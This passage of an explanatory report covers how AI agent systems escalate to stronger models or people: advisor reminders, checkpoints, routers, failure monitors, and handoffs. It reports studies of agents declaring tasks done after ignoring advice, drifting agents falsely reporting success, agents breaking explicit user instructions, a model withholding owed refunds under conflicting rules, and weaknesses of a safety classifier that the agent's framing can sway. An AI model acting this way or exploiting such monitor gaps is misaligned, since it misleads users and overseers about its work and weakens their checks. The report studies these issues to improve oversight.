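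The reminder raised Haiku 4.5's pass rate by about 7 percentage points in an internal evaluation. It had no measurable effect on Sonnet and slightly lowered Opus's pass rate, so Anthropic advises developers not to use it with Opus.

These results come closest to isolating the effect of the trigger, because the reminder is a single added message. But the message could also help by making the executor think about design decisions and possible failures. Giving the executor the same hint without mentioning the advisor would separate the two effects.

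The reminder leaves the decision to the executor, but the executor usually calls the advisor immediately. Haiku did so in 98% of reminded runs and Sonnet in 74%. Haiku is unlikely to have just noticed a difficult decision in 98% of its tasks. It seems to treat the reminder as an instruction to call, so the reminder works almost like an external trigger.

An immediate call helps if the executor would otherwise never have called, but it can do harm if the executor would have called later with more to show the advisor. On tasks where the executor usually made its first unprompted call at turn 7 or later, a reminder at turn 2 was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points.

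On the invoice bug, the small model might have read only the bug report by turn 2. The advisor could then suggest looking at how the program handles dates, which the small model would probably have done anyway. By turn 7, the small model might have opened both the formatting function and the code that saves invoices, and the advisor could then point to the time-zone conversion. But if the small model has already consulted the advisor at turn 2, it may not ask again.

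The same reminder can help one executor and hurt another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early call raises the pass rate by 10 points compared with no call, and that a later, better-informed call raises it by 14. Suppose also that the reminder makes every run call early and that no run calls twice.

- An executor that would have called later in 20% of runs already gains 2.8 points from the advisor. The reminder raises the gain to 10, an improvement of 7.2 points.
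- An executor that would have called in 95% of runs already gains 13.3 points. The reminder lowers the gain to 10, a loss of 3.3 points.

With these numbers, the reminder makes no difference if the executor would have called the advisor in about 71% of runs anyway. An average effect of zero, such as Sonnet's, could therefore combine gains on some tasks with losses on others.

The evidence that early calls do harm is a correlation across types of work, so something else about those tasks could explain the drop. On one browsing workload, where 86% of runs already included a call, the reminder raised the call rate without lowering performance, whereas under the invented numbers performance would have fallen by about 2 points. Early calls may have been nearly as useful as later ones there, or the executor may have called a second time.

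Anthropic recommends measuring when the executor usually makes its first call and setting the reminder after that point. If the first call usually comes at turn 7, a reminder at turn 8 reaches only runs that have passed that point. For a mix of simple and complex tasks, Anthropic suggests waiting until at least turn 3, so that two-turn tasks finish before the reminder appears.

A reminder also shouldn't accompany an instruction to save the advisor for cases of real uncertainty, because the two conflict, and newer models can react badly to such conflicts. Martin (2026), in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, describes a customer-support test in which contradictory rules about refunds led Opus 5.5 to withhold four refunds it owed while it unnecessarily asked the customer to confirm.

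### A mandatory call before the first edit

Anthropic also offers instructions that require the executor to consult the advisor before it first writes a file, edits one or runs a command that changes anything, even for a one-line edit. Like the transfusion entry on the hospital call lists, this requirement covers cases where the executor would otherwise skip the call because the task looks too simple.

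On an internal coding benchmark, a set of instructions containing this rule raised Haiku 4.5's pass rate by about 7.5 points over the built-in description. If better calls explain the gain, Haiku had been failing at least seven or eight tasks in every hundred that it could have passed with a call to the advisor at the right time.

It is unclear how much the checkpoint itself contributed, because the rest of the prompt changed too. The new instructions also require a call before the executor commits to an interpretation, when it gets stuck, when it considers changing its approach and when it believes it has finished. They add a call for questions of design and risk, and require the executor to give the advice serious weight. The one-message reminder gave Haiku a similar gain, although in a different test. This suggests that much of the improvement comes from getting Haiku to call at all.

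On a browsing benchmark of 1,266 questions, the same instructions lowered Haiku's accuracy by about 4 percentage points, or around 50 questions. If Haiku tried each question once, that drop is near the limit of what chance could plausibly produce.

The rule about edits probably didn't cause this loss, since answering a question from web pages normally involves no edits. The other instructions are more likely causes. One requires a call before any response that consists only of analysis or a recommendation, which could easily include the final answer to a research question. A general demand for calls may also bring in the advisor before the executor has found any useful pages. The browsing result is therefore a reason to avoid these instructions on research tasks, but it is weak evidence against a checkpoint before edits.

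For work that mixes coding and lookup, Anthropic recommends either a milder set of instructions without the hard rule or switching between sets according to the type of work. The milder set is meant to produce two or three calls per coding task. The executor makes the first call after it has read enough to understand the task but before it starts substantive work, and another when it believes it has finished. It has to save its work before that last call, because the session could end while it waits for the reply.

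Opus received a shorter addition, containing only the checkpoint and the rule about design and risk questions. Its pass rate rose by 7 to 10 points on tasks where it had been calling the advisor too rarely. But it also began making unnecessary calls on tasks whose first step needed no planning, and the net effect on a mixed workload was roughly zero.

The result may have been flat because the unnecessary calls caused some failures and cancelled out the gains, or because the tasks where Opus had called too rarely were a small part of the workload. If those tasks made up a fifth of the workload, a gain of 7 to 10 points on them would raise the overall pass rate by only 1.4 to 2 points, which a test could easily miss. In the second case, the checkpoint would still improve results slightly, but the developer would have to pay for many calls.

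The gain of 7 to 10 points could also be somewhat too high. If Anthropic chose these tasks partly because Opus had failed them without calling the advisor, Opus would probably have done better on a second attempt anyway.

| Change to the trigger | Executor | Change in pass rate or accuracy | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder at turn 2 | Haiku 4.5 | about +7 points | Only the text of the reminder |
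| Reminder at turn 2 | Sonnet | none measurable | Only the text of the reminder |
| Reminder at turn 2 | Opus | slightly lower | Only the text of the reminder |
| Mandatory call, coding | Haiku 4.5 | about +7.5 points | Other rules on when to call and how to treat advice |
| Mandatory call, browsing | Haiku 4.5 | about −4 points | Other rules on when to call and how to treat advice |
| Mandatory call, tasks with too few calls | Opus | about +7 to +10 points | A rule about design and risk questions |
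| Mandatory call, mixed work | Opus | roughly flat | A rule about design and risk questions |

The current wording of the checkpoint also differs from the wording Anthropic tested. After the tests, Anthropic added an exemption for commands that only read, such as listing files or searching their contents. Without it, an executor could have interpreted the checkpoint as requiring a call before it had looked at anything. The exemption should lead to better-informed calls, but the published gains and losses come from tests of the older wording.

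### Stronger executors gain less

The advisor helps less as the executor's ability approaches its own. Anthropic allows models of equal ability to advise each other, and a second review can still catch a mistake. But two similar models are likely to fail on many of the same tasks, so the rescue rate falls. Each call still costs as much, and the advice can still lead the executor to abandon a right answer. An extra call can therefore be worthwhile for Haiku but wasteful for Opus.

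Other compulsory steps also tend to help stronger models little. In the customer-support test, Martin added six outdated features to a clean prompt, one at a time, including a mandatory six-step procedure and an instruction to verify twice. An automated audit that removed such features from Opus 5.5's prompts lowered costs by 9% and raised accuracy by about 2 points. Martin attributes the accuracy gain to removing three of the other features, including the contradictory refund rules, so the procedure and the double-checking seem mainly to have wasted money. Unlike these steps, which made the model repeat its own work, a call to a stronger model can add something the executor lacks.

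The measurements may not hold for newer versions of the same models. The gains for Haiku were measured on version 4.5, while Anthropic's sample code now applies the reminder to Haiku 5.5. If the newer version calls the advisor more often by itself, the reminder could help less or start to replace better calls that the model would have made without it. A developer can check this by running the model without the reminder, counting how many runs include a call, and recording the turn at which the first call comes.

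### Forcing the call through software

Reminders and written rules work only if the executor follows them. Anthropic's only trigger that leaves the executor no choice is a setting in the programming interface that forces it to use a particular tool in its next response. A developer can use this setting to make the executor call the advisor at a chosen point.

The newest models don't accept forced calls. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation listed two such executors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and the current version adds Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic recommends the reminder for these models instead, although in its own tests the reminder had no measurable effect on Sonnet and slightly hurt Opus.

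Developers whose own software carries out the edits can still enforce a checkpoint by blocking the first edit until the executor has called the advisor. The executor could read files and run harmless commands before then, so the advisor would have some context.

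## Routers, checkers and monitors that escalate for the executor

Blocking the first edit brings in the supervisor on every task that involves an edit, including the easy ones. Software can be more selective if it estimates whether the executor needs help, either before the work starts, during it, or when there is an answer to check. Later estimates can use more evidence, but by then the executor has spent more money and may have done damage.

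### Predicting difficulty from the request

Two early systems, FrugalGPT and RouteLLM, chose between models to answer single questions. FrugalGPT is a cascade, and RouteLLM is a router trained on human preference data. A router takes little compute because it reads only the request and runs once. But the text of a bug report often doesn't show how hard the bug is to fix, since a typo and a fault spread across several modules can lead to similar reports.

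*SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this limits routers on SWE-bench Verified. Three conventional routers predicted from the bug report whether a cheap model would fix the bug, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.57, close to chance. A 7B language model trained for the same job reached 0.61 to 0.62.

SWE-Router lets the cheap model work for up to four turns before deciding whether to switch to the stronger one. The 7B model then reads the work so far and estimates the cheap model's chance of success. If the estimate is too low, the stronger model starts again from the original report. Trying the cheap model first adds little to the cost, since a whole task cost about 3 cents with GPT-5-mini and 78 cents with Gemini 3 Pro.

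Son and colleagues prove that the extra exploratory turns can't make the best possible routing decision worse, but a trained router isn't the best possible one, and their results are mixed. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the cheap model, a score for the overall trade-off between cost and bugs fixed rose from 0.63 without them to 0.78 with two. The AUROC didn't improve, so the turns hadn't made the router better at predicting whether the cheap model would succeed. They may have helped it find the bugs where the stronger model was worth paying for, but the test set had only 100 bugs, so chance could also explain much of the gain. On another test set, with GPT-5-mini, the extra turns lowered the score from 0.63 to between 0.48 and 0.55.

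A router can also read the executor's internal activations. *LEASH* does this before the first step and after every step. It compares the current activations with those from the executor's past successes and failures, and hands over the task permanently if they look too much like the failures. On OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks, this scored 6.6 to 11.9 points higher, depending on the executor, than handing over the same share of tasks at random.

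In the case with the largest gain, about half of the gain came from monitoring the strong model after a handover and making it reconsider doubtful actions, rather than from choosing when to escalate. Without that feature, the advantage over random handovers was about 6 points.

### Watching for stalls and drift

The simplest monitors track quantities such as elapsed time, money spent or repeated commands. The software in *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) searches the execution record, without using a model, for a command that has failed twice in the same way. When it finds one, it tells the executor to try something else, but a developer could use the same signal to call a supervisor.

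Counting repeated actions doesn't show whether the repetition is necessary. An agent that clicks "next page" ten times may be stuck, or it may be reading a long list. *CANDID* (2026) therefore uses rules only to flag a possible loop, and the system intervenes only after the local model confirms it.

A monitor's results depend heavily on its alarm threshold. In *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), a rule based on how often a coding agent cycled through the same states caught 11.3% of failures without a false alarm at one threshold. At a lower one, it caught 85.2% of failures, and 86.4% of its alarms were correct. Most of the runs failed, however, so most alarms would be correct even if the monitor were uninformative. The paper gives a lift of 1.02 for the monitor on these runs, which in the usual sense of the term means that a run with an alarm was only about 2% more likely to fail than the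 average run.

In *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained small text classifiers to watch for two common failures. In a stall, the agent keeps acting without making progress. One small model, EvoCUA-8B, took 2.8 times as many steps in failed runs as in successful ones. In a drift, each step looks reasonable but leads towards the wrong goal, and the agent may finish by reporting success.

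The Stuck Monitor reads the executor's latest reasoning and actions and outputs the probability of a stall. If the probability is high, the larger model takes over. A drifting run shows no signs of a stall, so a separate Milestone Monitor also reads the task and estimates whether the executor has just completed a meaningful part of it. If so, a stronger model compares the screen with the goal and takes over if something is wrong.

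EvoCUA-8B alone completed 43.3% of the OSWorld tasks, and the larger Kimi K2.5 completed 60.1% at 13 cents per task. With the monitors controlling which model ran, the pair completed 58.2% at 5 cents per task. Checking at fixed intervals gave 55.1% at 7 cents. The gap was wider on WebArena, a set of shorter web tasks, where the monitors gave 58.8% and fixed intervals gave 52.5%. In a run of only ten steps, checking every few steps can easily miss the moment when escalating would help.

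On held-out data, the Stuck Monitor found 92% of stalls, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The Milestone Monitor's corresponding figures were 65% and 59%. A stronger language model labeled the test data, so these figures measure agreement with that model.

Kimi took part in 48.2% of the tasks. Assigning it the same share at random would have produced a success rate of about 51%, so the monitors added roughly 7 points over random choice. This advantage nearly disappeared when *LEASH*, a paper on a rival system, retested the released monitor with the same small model but with Claude Opus 5 as the supervisor. Opus took part in 49.6% of tasks, and the success rate was 58.4%, compared with about 57.5% for random choice. Perhaps Opus does better when it handles a whole task than when it takes over one that has already gone wrong.

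False alarms interrupt runs that would have succeeded. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6B model to predict failure from the bug report and the executor's last eight steps. With the threshold set to stop about 5% of successful runs, the model saved 20.4% of the tokens that Qwen3.6-27B would have used. Stopping runs based on length alone saved 11.4%, more than half as much.

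When the threshold was set to stop 25% of the runs that would have succeeded, restarting all stopped runs from scratch barely changed the success rate, from 66.6% to 66.8%. The new attempts rescued about as many runs as the false alarms had spoiled. Offering each new attempt the edits from the stopped run raised the rate to 71.8%. Wang, Lyu and colleagues restarted the same model each time. If a stronger model took over instead, false alarms would probably spoil fewer tasks, but on about 17 of every 100 tasks, the developer would pay for the stronger model when the executor would have succeeded alone.

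### Checking each proposed step

A system can also check an action before the executor takes it. In *R2V Agent* (Hemadri, Mohammed and colleagues, 2026), the small model proposes five actions at each step and a lightweight verifier scores them. For code, the verifier runs smoke tests, quick checks that the program works at all. A router combines these scores with token entropy and other signals to estimate the chance that the run will fail. If the chance is too high, the large model takes the step.

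The table gives the success rate, then the share of steps that went to the large model. The router with hindsight is given information that no real system could have, namely which runs the small model will fail.

| Trigger | Short programs | Household tasks | Terminal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (small model alone) | 91.9%, 0% | 64.6%, 0% | 81.1%, 0% |
| Token entropy | 92.9%, 0.8% | 64.6%, 0% | 87.4%, 4.1% |
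| Hand-written rules | 97.4%, 26.6% | 98.4%, 99.9% | 95.0%, 66.0% |
| R2V | 94.3%, 0.6% | 98.2%, 41.7% | 93.3%, 33.9% |
| Router with hindsight | 98.6%, 8.1% | 98.6%, 35.4% | 97.8%, 18.4% |

On the household tasks, the entropy trigger never called the large model, although the small one failed more than a third of the time. R2V recovered nearly all of those failures. However, Hemadri and colleagues had deliberately disturbed the runs, for example by hiding part of what the agent could observe. The household verifier scores the quality of observations, so it measures the kind of problem they had introduced. The terminal results come from only about 13 test tasks, each run under several disturbances.

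R2V did worst on short programs, where it recovered about a third of the failures that the router with hindsight recovered. A smoke test can't detect a program that runs normally but gives the wrong answer.

### Pausing before a risky action

Some monitors assess how much harm the next action could do rather than how likely the executor is to fail. In Claude Code's auto mode, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a language-model classifier reviews shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder before they take effect. It reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, then allows or blocks the pending action. A quick filter clears most actions, and a slower review examines the rest.

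The classifier targets honest mistakes as well as excessive initiative. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent learns why and looks for a safer route. The software brings in the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

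The quick filter alone would block 8.5% of harmless actions. The slower review cuts this to 0.4%, but the share of harmful actions that get through rises from 6.6% to 17%, or about nine of 52 real cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user.

The classifier doesn't review edits inside the project folder, because the user can inspect and reverse them with version control, so the invoice edit would go ahead without any check. This kind of risk monitor can stop an agent from deleting a database, but it isn't meant to detect ordinary bad code.

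People catch fewer dangerous commands than the classifier does. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks where one permission prompt contained a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more prompts, a sign of alert fatigue. They might have been more careful with their own projects, where a mistake would have affected them.

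### Checking the answer

A test suite runs the finished program and reports which tests it passes. It takes little compute and doesn't depend on the executor's confidence, but it misses anything nobody thought to test. A scorer reads the answer and outputs a number, which usually requires another model call. A disagreement check has a second model do the same task and escalates if the answers differ, which can take as much compute as the original work.

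How well a scorer decides when to escalate depends on the information it uses. *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving for Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (Kar and Kumar, 2025) describes a system in which 4,096 small agents work on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A verifier scores each agent to decide whether it may act alone or must pass its decision to DeepSeek, a stronger model. The score adds up the agent's record of success, the easiness of its position, a bonus for previous attempts and the agent's own confidence, but doesn't take the proposed move into account. If the total is too low, the agent must pass the decision to DeepSeek.

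Two parts of that formula work against its purpose. Confidence raises the total even when the agent is wrong. Each failed attempt raises it too, so an agent that keeps failing becomes less likely to get help. Kar and Kumar don't report how often the verifier called DeepSeek or whether those calls were needed.

Better information can help a checker catch errors it would otherwise miss. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes a language model that failed to flag a faulty answer without the source passages but flagged it once it could read them.

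### When the checker makes the same mistake

An outside check can catch a confident error only if the checker doesn't make the same error. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models that judge the same claims will both accept a false one. Let p₁ and p₂ be their error rates on false claims, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The chance that both accept a false claim is

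p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the executor accepts 10% of false claims and the checker accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims get past both, so the checker catches 95% of the executor's errors. If the checker accepts only false claims that the executor also accepts, 5% get past both, and the checker catches only half of the executor's errors. Measuring each model's accuracy separately would not reveal the difference.

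Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models and found that using a checker from a different model family, the obvious remedy, helps less than one might expect. With one method of reading the models' judgements from their activations, the correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the rate of shared errors rose from 8.4% within families to 8.9% across them.

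The formula helps explain this. In the example above, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 2.9% to 2.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and halving the checker's error rate reduces them to 1.9%. An accurate checker from the executor's own family can therefore be a better choice than a less accurate one from another family.

A more accurate checker may also share more errors with other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capability rises. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper, specialised judge, so passing cases from that judge to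 the language models brought little improvement.

Asking two models opposite questions can expose some errors they share, even when the right answer isn't known. If both answer yes when asked whether 61 is larger than 72, and yes again when asked whether it is smaller, both have made a mistake, and the software can escalate the case. The check misses the error if both answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

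Checking different evidence may help more than using a different model. In the invoice bug example, a second model that read the edited function and the corrected export would probably approve the repair for the same reasons the executor did. A simple query for the dates in the database would reveal the fault.

A checker can perform worse when it sees more information from the executor. Anthropic's auto mode classifier became worse at catching harmful actions when it could read the agent's explanations and tool results. Anthropic suggests that the agent's framing influenced the classifier's decisions. An executor that believes a wrong diagnosis will also explain it persuasively.

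### What usage data can show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares how often Claude Code stopped to ask a question with how often people interrupted it, using about 500,000 sessions. The person is the supervisor here, so a question is a self-triggered escalation and an interruption is an externally triggered one. Both became more common as tasks grew more complex, but questions increased faster. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked questions more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it.

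The agent may have some sense of when a task is hard, but a simpler explanation for this pattern is that complex tasks contain more decisions. An agent with the same small chance of asking at every decision would ask more often on complex tasks even if it couldn't recognise difficulty.

The reasons for stopping also differ from those in most of the experiments. In 35% of its stops, the agent offered a choice between approaches, and in 12% it asked for missing credentials or access. A stronger model couldn't supply a password or know which design the user prefers. People most often interrupted to add technical context or correct the agent (32%), or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Claude itself assigned these reasons, so they are approximate.

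Nobody knows which of the stops were needed. If 10 turns in every 100 need a question, an agent that asks in those 10 asks at the same rate as one that asks in 10 others. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

Interruptions are a rough measure of missed calls. Experienced users interrupted about 9% of turns. If 32% of those interruptions added context or corrected the agent, that is about 3% of all turns, and in some of these the agent could have got the same information sooner by asking. But this count excludes mistakes that nobody noticed. New users interrupted only 5% of turns, probably because more of them were approving each action in advance, so a higher rate doesn't mean that the agent was doing worse.

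An approval is weak evidence that a stop was unnecessary. Users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic, but the testers also approved 86% of the dangerous commands. Rejections are more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so stopping to discuss a plan seems much more likely to change the work than stopping before a single command.

Replaying a run can show more directly where the stronger model was needed. *TwinRouterBench* (2026) replaces the model at one step with a cheaper one and then finishes the run. If the run still succeeds in the same number of steps, the benchmark treats the cheaper model as good enough for that step. This method requires a task that researchers can reset and a reliable test of the result, and most ordinary sessions have neither.

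## What the supervisor is told and what its reply changes

A call at the right step still fails if the supervisor gets a misleading account of the problem or the executor ignores the answer. Suppose a checkpoint makes the small model with the invoice bug consult a stronger model before its first edit. The small model has read the function that formats dates but not the code that saves invoices. The stronger model's chance of spotting the mistake depends on how much of the small model's work it sees.

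### Passing the problem upwards

The executor can write the supervisor a summary, which is quick to read but contains only what the executor thinks is relevant. For example, the executor might report that an odd line in the formatter makes dates come out a day early, and ask how best to rewrite it. The supervisor would then answer a question about the formatter, even if the bug is elsewhere.

A distilled trace gives the supervisor more of the evidence. Shaikh's version contains the executor's partial reasoning, intermediate results, tool calls and their outputs, and any documents it retrieved. The trace is text because two different models generally can't read each other's internal state. The time the supervisor spends reading it counts towards the overhead of the call.

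When the executor calls Anthropic's advisor tool, the call itself is empty, and the tool forwards the whole transcript to the advisor. According to Anthropic, this includes the developer's instructions, the tool definitions, all earlier messages and tool results, and whatever the executor has written so far in the current turn. The executor can therefore ask a question by writing it as ordinary text just before the call.

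Forwarding everything lets the advisor pick up details that the small model didn't notice and would have left out of a summary, such as a comment about time zones in a file it opened. Summaries also leave out information in medicine. One trainee in *With a grain of salt?* said that the short sentence a supervisor hears omits much of what the trainee has learned from seeing the patient every week or so.

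Forwarding can't supply facts that the executor never gathered. The advisor has no tools, so it can't open the code that saves invoices. At best, it notices that the executor hasn't looked there and tells it to look, but it won't see what the executor finds without another call. By contrast, *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training* describes senior doctors who double-check clinical findings and read patient records behind the scenes.

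*Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) trains advisors on an executor's past failures. On database questions, its advisor was limited because it couldn't see how the database was organised. It had to infer this from the question, and the executor was getting that same inference wrong.

A call can also fail because the transcript is longer than the advisor can read at once.

### How much of the record helps

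In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a Qwen coding model at 181 points in 75 software tasks and had a second model finish the work from the same files. The second model was Qwen again, or a Gemma or Devstral model of similar size. With the full record of the earlier work, it needed 57% to 59% fewer steps than with the files alone, and it solved 6 to 15 percentage points more tasks. With short notes instead, it needed 20% to 46% fewer steps than with the files alone. The notes also raised the share of tasks solved, but only Devstral's gain was clearly more than chance.

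Ganz and colleagues found the opposite when the second model was much stronger than the first. The table shows how much of the quality gap the stronger model closed and the average cost per task, including the weaker model's work.

| What the stronger model received | Claude pair | GPT pair |
|---|---|---|
| Edited files and the full record | 47%, $1.61 | 36%, $0.36 |
| Edited files and a summary by the weaker model | 60%, $0.75 | 40%, $0.27 |
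| Edited files and a summary by the stronger model | 49%, $0.98 | 40%, $0.43 |
| Edited files only | 64%, $0.81 | 84%, $0.50 |
| Original files only (fresh start) | 100%, $0.90 | 100%, $0.51 |

The fresh start recovers the whole gap by construction, because Ganz and colleagues used the stronger model's own results for that row. Still, keeping the weaker model's edits solved fewer tasks than starting fresh and saved only 9 cents in the Claude pair and 1 cent in the GPT pair, so the edits, too, seem to have hindered the stronger model.

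The two studies are consistent if a record is about as good as the judgement of the model that produced it. Ganz and colleagues also tested the reverse switch, from the stronger model to the weaker one, where removing the record lowered quality in both pairs.

The stronger model may also have done poorly with the full record because it wasn't told that a different model had done the earlier work, so it read the weaker model's mistaken reasoning as its own. The prompts in the summary and files-only conditions did mention a previous agent. The advisor tool shows the advisor the transcript as quoted material, which may make the advisor less likely to adopt the executor's diagnosis, but this comparison doesn't test that.

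The effect also depends on the kind of task. Given the full record on web research, the stronger GPT model recovered 96% of the gap and needed about three fewer steps than when it started afresh. The supervisor can use the pages the executor found, but a wrong diagnosis from the executor can mislead it. A trace that kept the tool results and dropped the executor's conclusions might therefore work better than either the full record or a fresh start.

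### Structured formats for the call

Hospitals often teach staff to use a fixed format when they call a senior colleague, commonly SBAR (situation, background, assessment and recommendation). This helps callers remember each category of information, but they still can't mention what they haven't noticed. The small model could fill in all four parts truthfully and never mention the code that saves invoices. Asking what it has not yet checked would be more likely to expose the gap.

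Supervisors can partly make up for a poor presentation by asking questions. The review of workplace learning reports that gaps or inconsistencies in a trainee's account prompt the supervisor to probe further, and that inaccurate wording or conflicting details can make the supervisor less willing to leave the patient in the trainee's care. The advisor in Anthropic's tool gives only one reply per call, so any question it asks goes unanswered until the executor calls again.

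The structured notes in KC and Budathoki's experiment are a close software counterpart to a calling format. They have fields for the changed files, the test evidence, what remains uncertain, what to verify and what may need undoing. Software fills in some of these fields from the logs, so the first model can't leave them out. The structured notes did no better than free-form summaries, with solved rates within about one point of each other for every second model. Both kinds of note could mislead the second model when they omitted crucial evidence or when it trusted them too much.

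Preparing a call can also help the caller. The trainees in the focus groups said that presenting a case often clarified their thinking, and that even stepping away from the patient let them collect their thoughts. An executor that makes an empty call skips this preparation. A developer could ask it to write down its diagnosis and main doubt before calling, although a confident diagnosis might sway the advisor.

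### Advice, temporary takeover and full handover

| | What the supervisor does | Who decides that the work is finished |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Reads the run and writes a short reply | The executor |
| Temporary takeover | Carries out several steps | Usually the executor, once it has control again |
| Full handover | Carries out all the remaining steps | The supervisor |

Advice is usually the cheapest option because the supervisor writes little. In Anthropic's tool, the visible part of an advisor's reply is typically 400 to 700 tokens. In Sowietzki and colleagues' tests on software bugs, a call cost about 5 cents on average, and their learned controller made 2.8 calls per task. Each task cost 21 cents more than with the executor alone, and the calls account for about 14 cents of that. Much of the rest probably paid for extra work that the advice prompted.

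The drawback is that the executor still judges the result. With the invoice bug, it would probably check the date on the export again and see nothing wrong. In a full handover, the supervisor judges the result instead, at the prices in the table above, but then no stronger model checks the supervisor's work.

A temporary takeover, as in AgentCollab, lies between the two. The supervisor gets the task past a hard step, and the executor has to build on that work. The reverse switches tested by Ganz and colleagues, in which a stronger model starts a task and a weaker one finishes it, resemble the second half of such a takeover. In the Claude pair, the weaker model kept 50% of the stronger model's quality advantage when it was given the full record and 28% when it was given only the edited files. In the GPT pair, it kept 79% and 53%. A system that returns control to the executor should therefore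 give it the full record of the supervisor's work.

### Whether executors follow advice

Weaker models often ignore good advice. Sowietzki and colleagues had a language model assign a main cause to each failed run. On the software bugs, 52% of runs under their learned controller failed. Ignored advice was the main cause of 58% of those failures, or about 30% of all the controller's runs.

A human check of 40 failed runs matched the model's label in 35 of them, but in only 7 of the 10 that used the learned controller, so the 58% is approximate. The check did confirm that whenever the advisor's final review said the work was off track, the executor had received the advice, changed nothing and declared the task done.

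Following the advice would not have rescued all of these runs. If it had, the pair would have solved about 78% of the tasks, well above the 62% that the stronger model solved alone.

The timing of advice seems to affect whether the executor uses it. When calls came at random points, at a similar rate per task, ignored advice was the main cause of 16% of failures, or about 17 runs, compared with about 45 runs under the learned controller. Executors ignored advice most often just before submission, when the controller made many of its calls and acting on advice meant reopening work that looked finished. In customer-service tasks, the rate of ignored advice stayed below 7%, perhaps because the executor could use a suggestion in its next message.

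In the training runs, even a first call just before submission, when the latest output showed no error, raised the estimated chance of success by 54 percentage points. The uncertainty range is wide (15 to 85 points) but entirely above zero. A developer could try to keep more of this benefit by having the software block submission until the advisor has received a response to its objection.

*Collective Reasoning, Single-Writer Execution* (2026) found similar resistance in a system where specialist models review an executor's plan. The reviewers proposed a different next step in 12 rounds. The executor adopted part of the suggestion in two of them and kept its own plan in ten. It departed from its planned action in 3 of those 12 rounds, compared with 30 of the 75 rounds in which the reviewers agreed with it, so there is no sign that disagreement made it more likely to change course. The reviewers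 weren't necessarily stronger than the executor, and it may have been right to keep its plan.

Agents also disregard their users. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, 13.0% of the reports involved an agent breaking an explicit instruction, and another 11.5% involved one departing from the expected course, such as a plan the user had accepted. These are shares of reported failures, so they don't show how often agents do this in ordinary use.

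The form of the advice also matters. In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, small 4-billion-parameter executors gained more from being told exactly what to do than from being told to reason more carefully. A finance agent built on a large frontier model gained mostly from general directives, such as covering every entity named in the query. On the invoice bug, "check your assumptions" might be enough for a strong executor, but a small one probably needs to be told which conversion to inspect.

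### When advice conflicts with the evidence

An executor shouldn't follow advice blindly, because it sometimes has better information than the supervisor. Suppose the two disagree, exactly one of them is right, and their errors are independent. If the executor is 70% sure of its diagnosis and the supervisor is right 90% of the time, the odds in the executor's favour are 0.7 × 0.1 to 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.07 to 0.27, so its diagnosis has about a 21% chance of being right. If the executor had read the answer directly in a file and was rightly 98% sure, the odds would be 0.098 to 0.018, and the chance would be about 84%.

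This calculation fails when the executor's confidence is wrong, as with the invoice bug. Anthropic's suggested instructions refer to kinds of evidence instead. Under them, the executor should give the advice serious weight, and depart from it if a recommended step fails in practice or a primary source contradicts a specific claim. A passing test the executor wrote itself doesn't count, because it may not check for the problem the advisor raised. The small model therefore couldn't reject advice about time zones by pointing to a correct date on the export.

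If the executor has already found data that conflict with the advisor's advice, the instructions tell it not to switch silently. It should call the advisor again, state both positions and ask "which constraint breaks the tie?" The advisor has seen the data but may have given them too little weight.

Anthropic justifies the extra call by saying that committing to the wrong approach would be worse. That is true if the approach is wrong, but the executor has to allow for the chance that it isn't. In the 70% example, following the supervisor leaves a 21% chance of error. If an error is as bad as making four calls, the expected loss is about 0.8 calls, so another call wouldn't be worthwhile even if it always settled the question. If an error is as bad as making 20 calls, the expected loss is about four calls, and asking again is clearly worthwhile. Anthropic doesn't report a separate measurement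 of how well this instruction works.

One early failure is also weak evidence against the advice. Sowietzki and colleagues studied calls made midway through software tasks, after an error and at least one earlier call. Consulting again made the next step 35 percentage points less likely to run without error, but raised the estimated chance of final success by 23 points, a gain that could be due to chance. Still, it makes sense that good advice would often break something before it fixes the problem, and an executor that gave up at the first error would lose the benefit.

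Making executors more obedient is risky because they would also follow bad advice. *Under the Influence* (2026) tests this by pairing agents with an advisor that is secretly either helpful or malicious and makes a suggestion at every step.

### Whether the reply affects the next call

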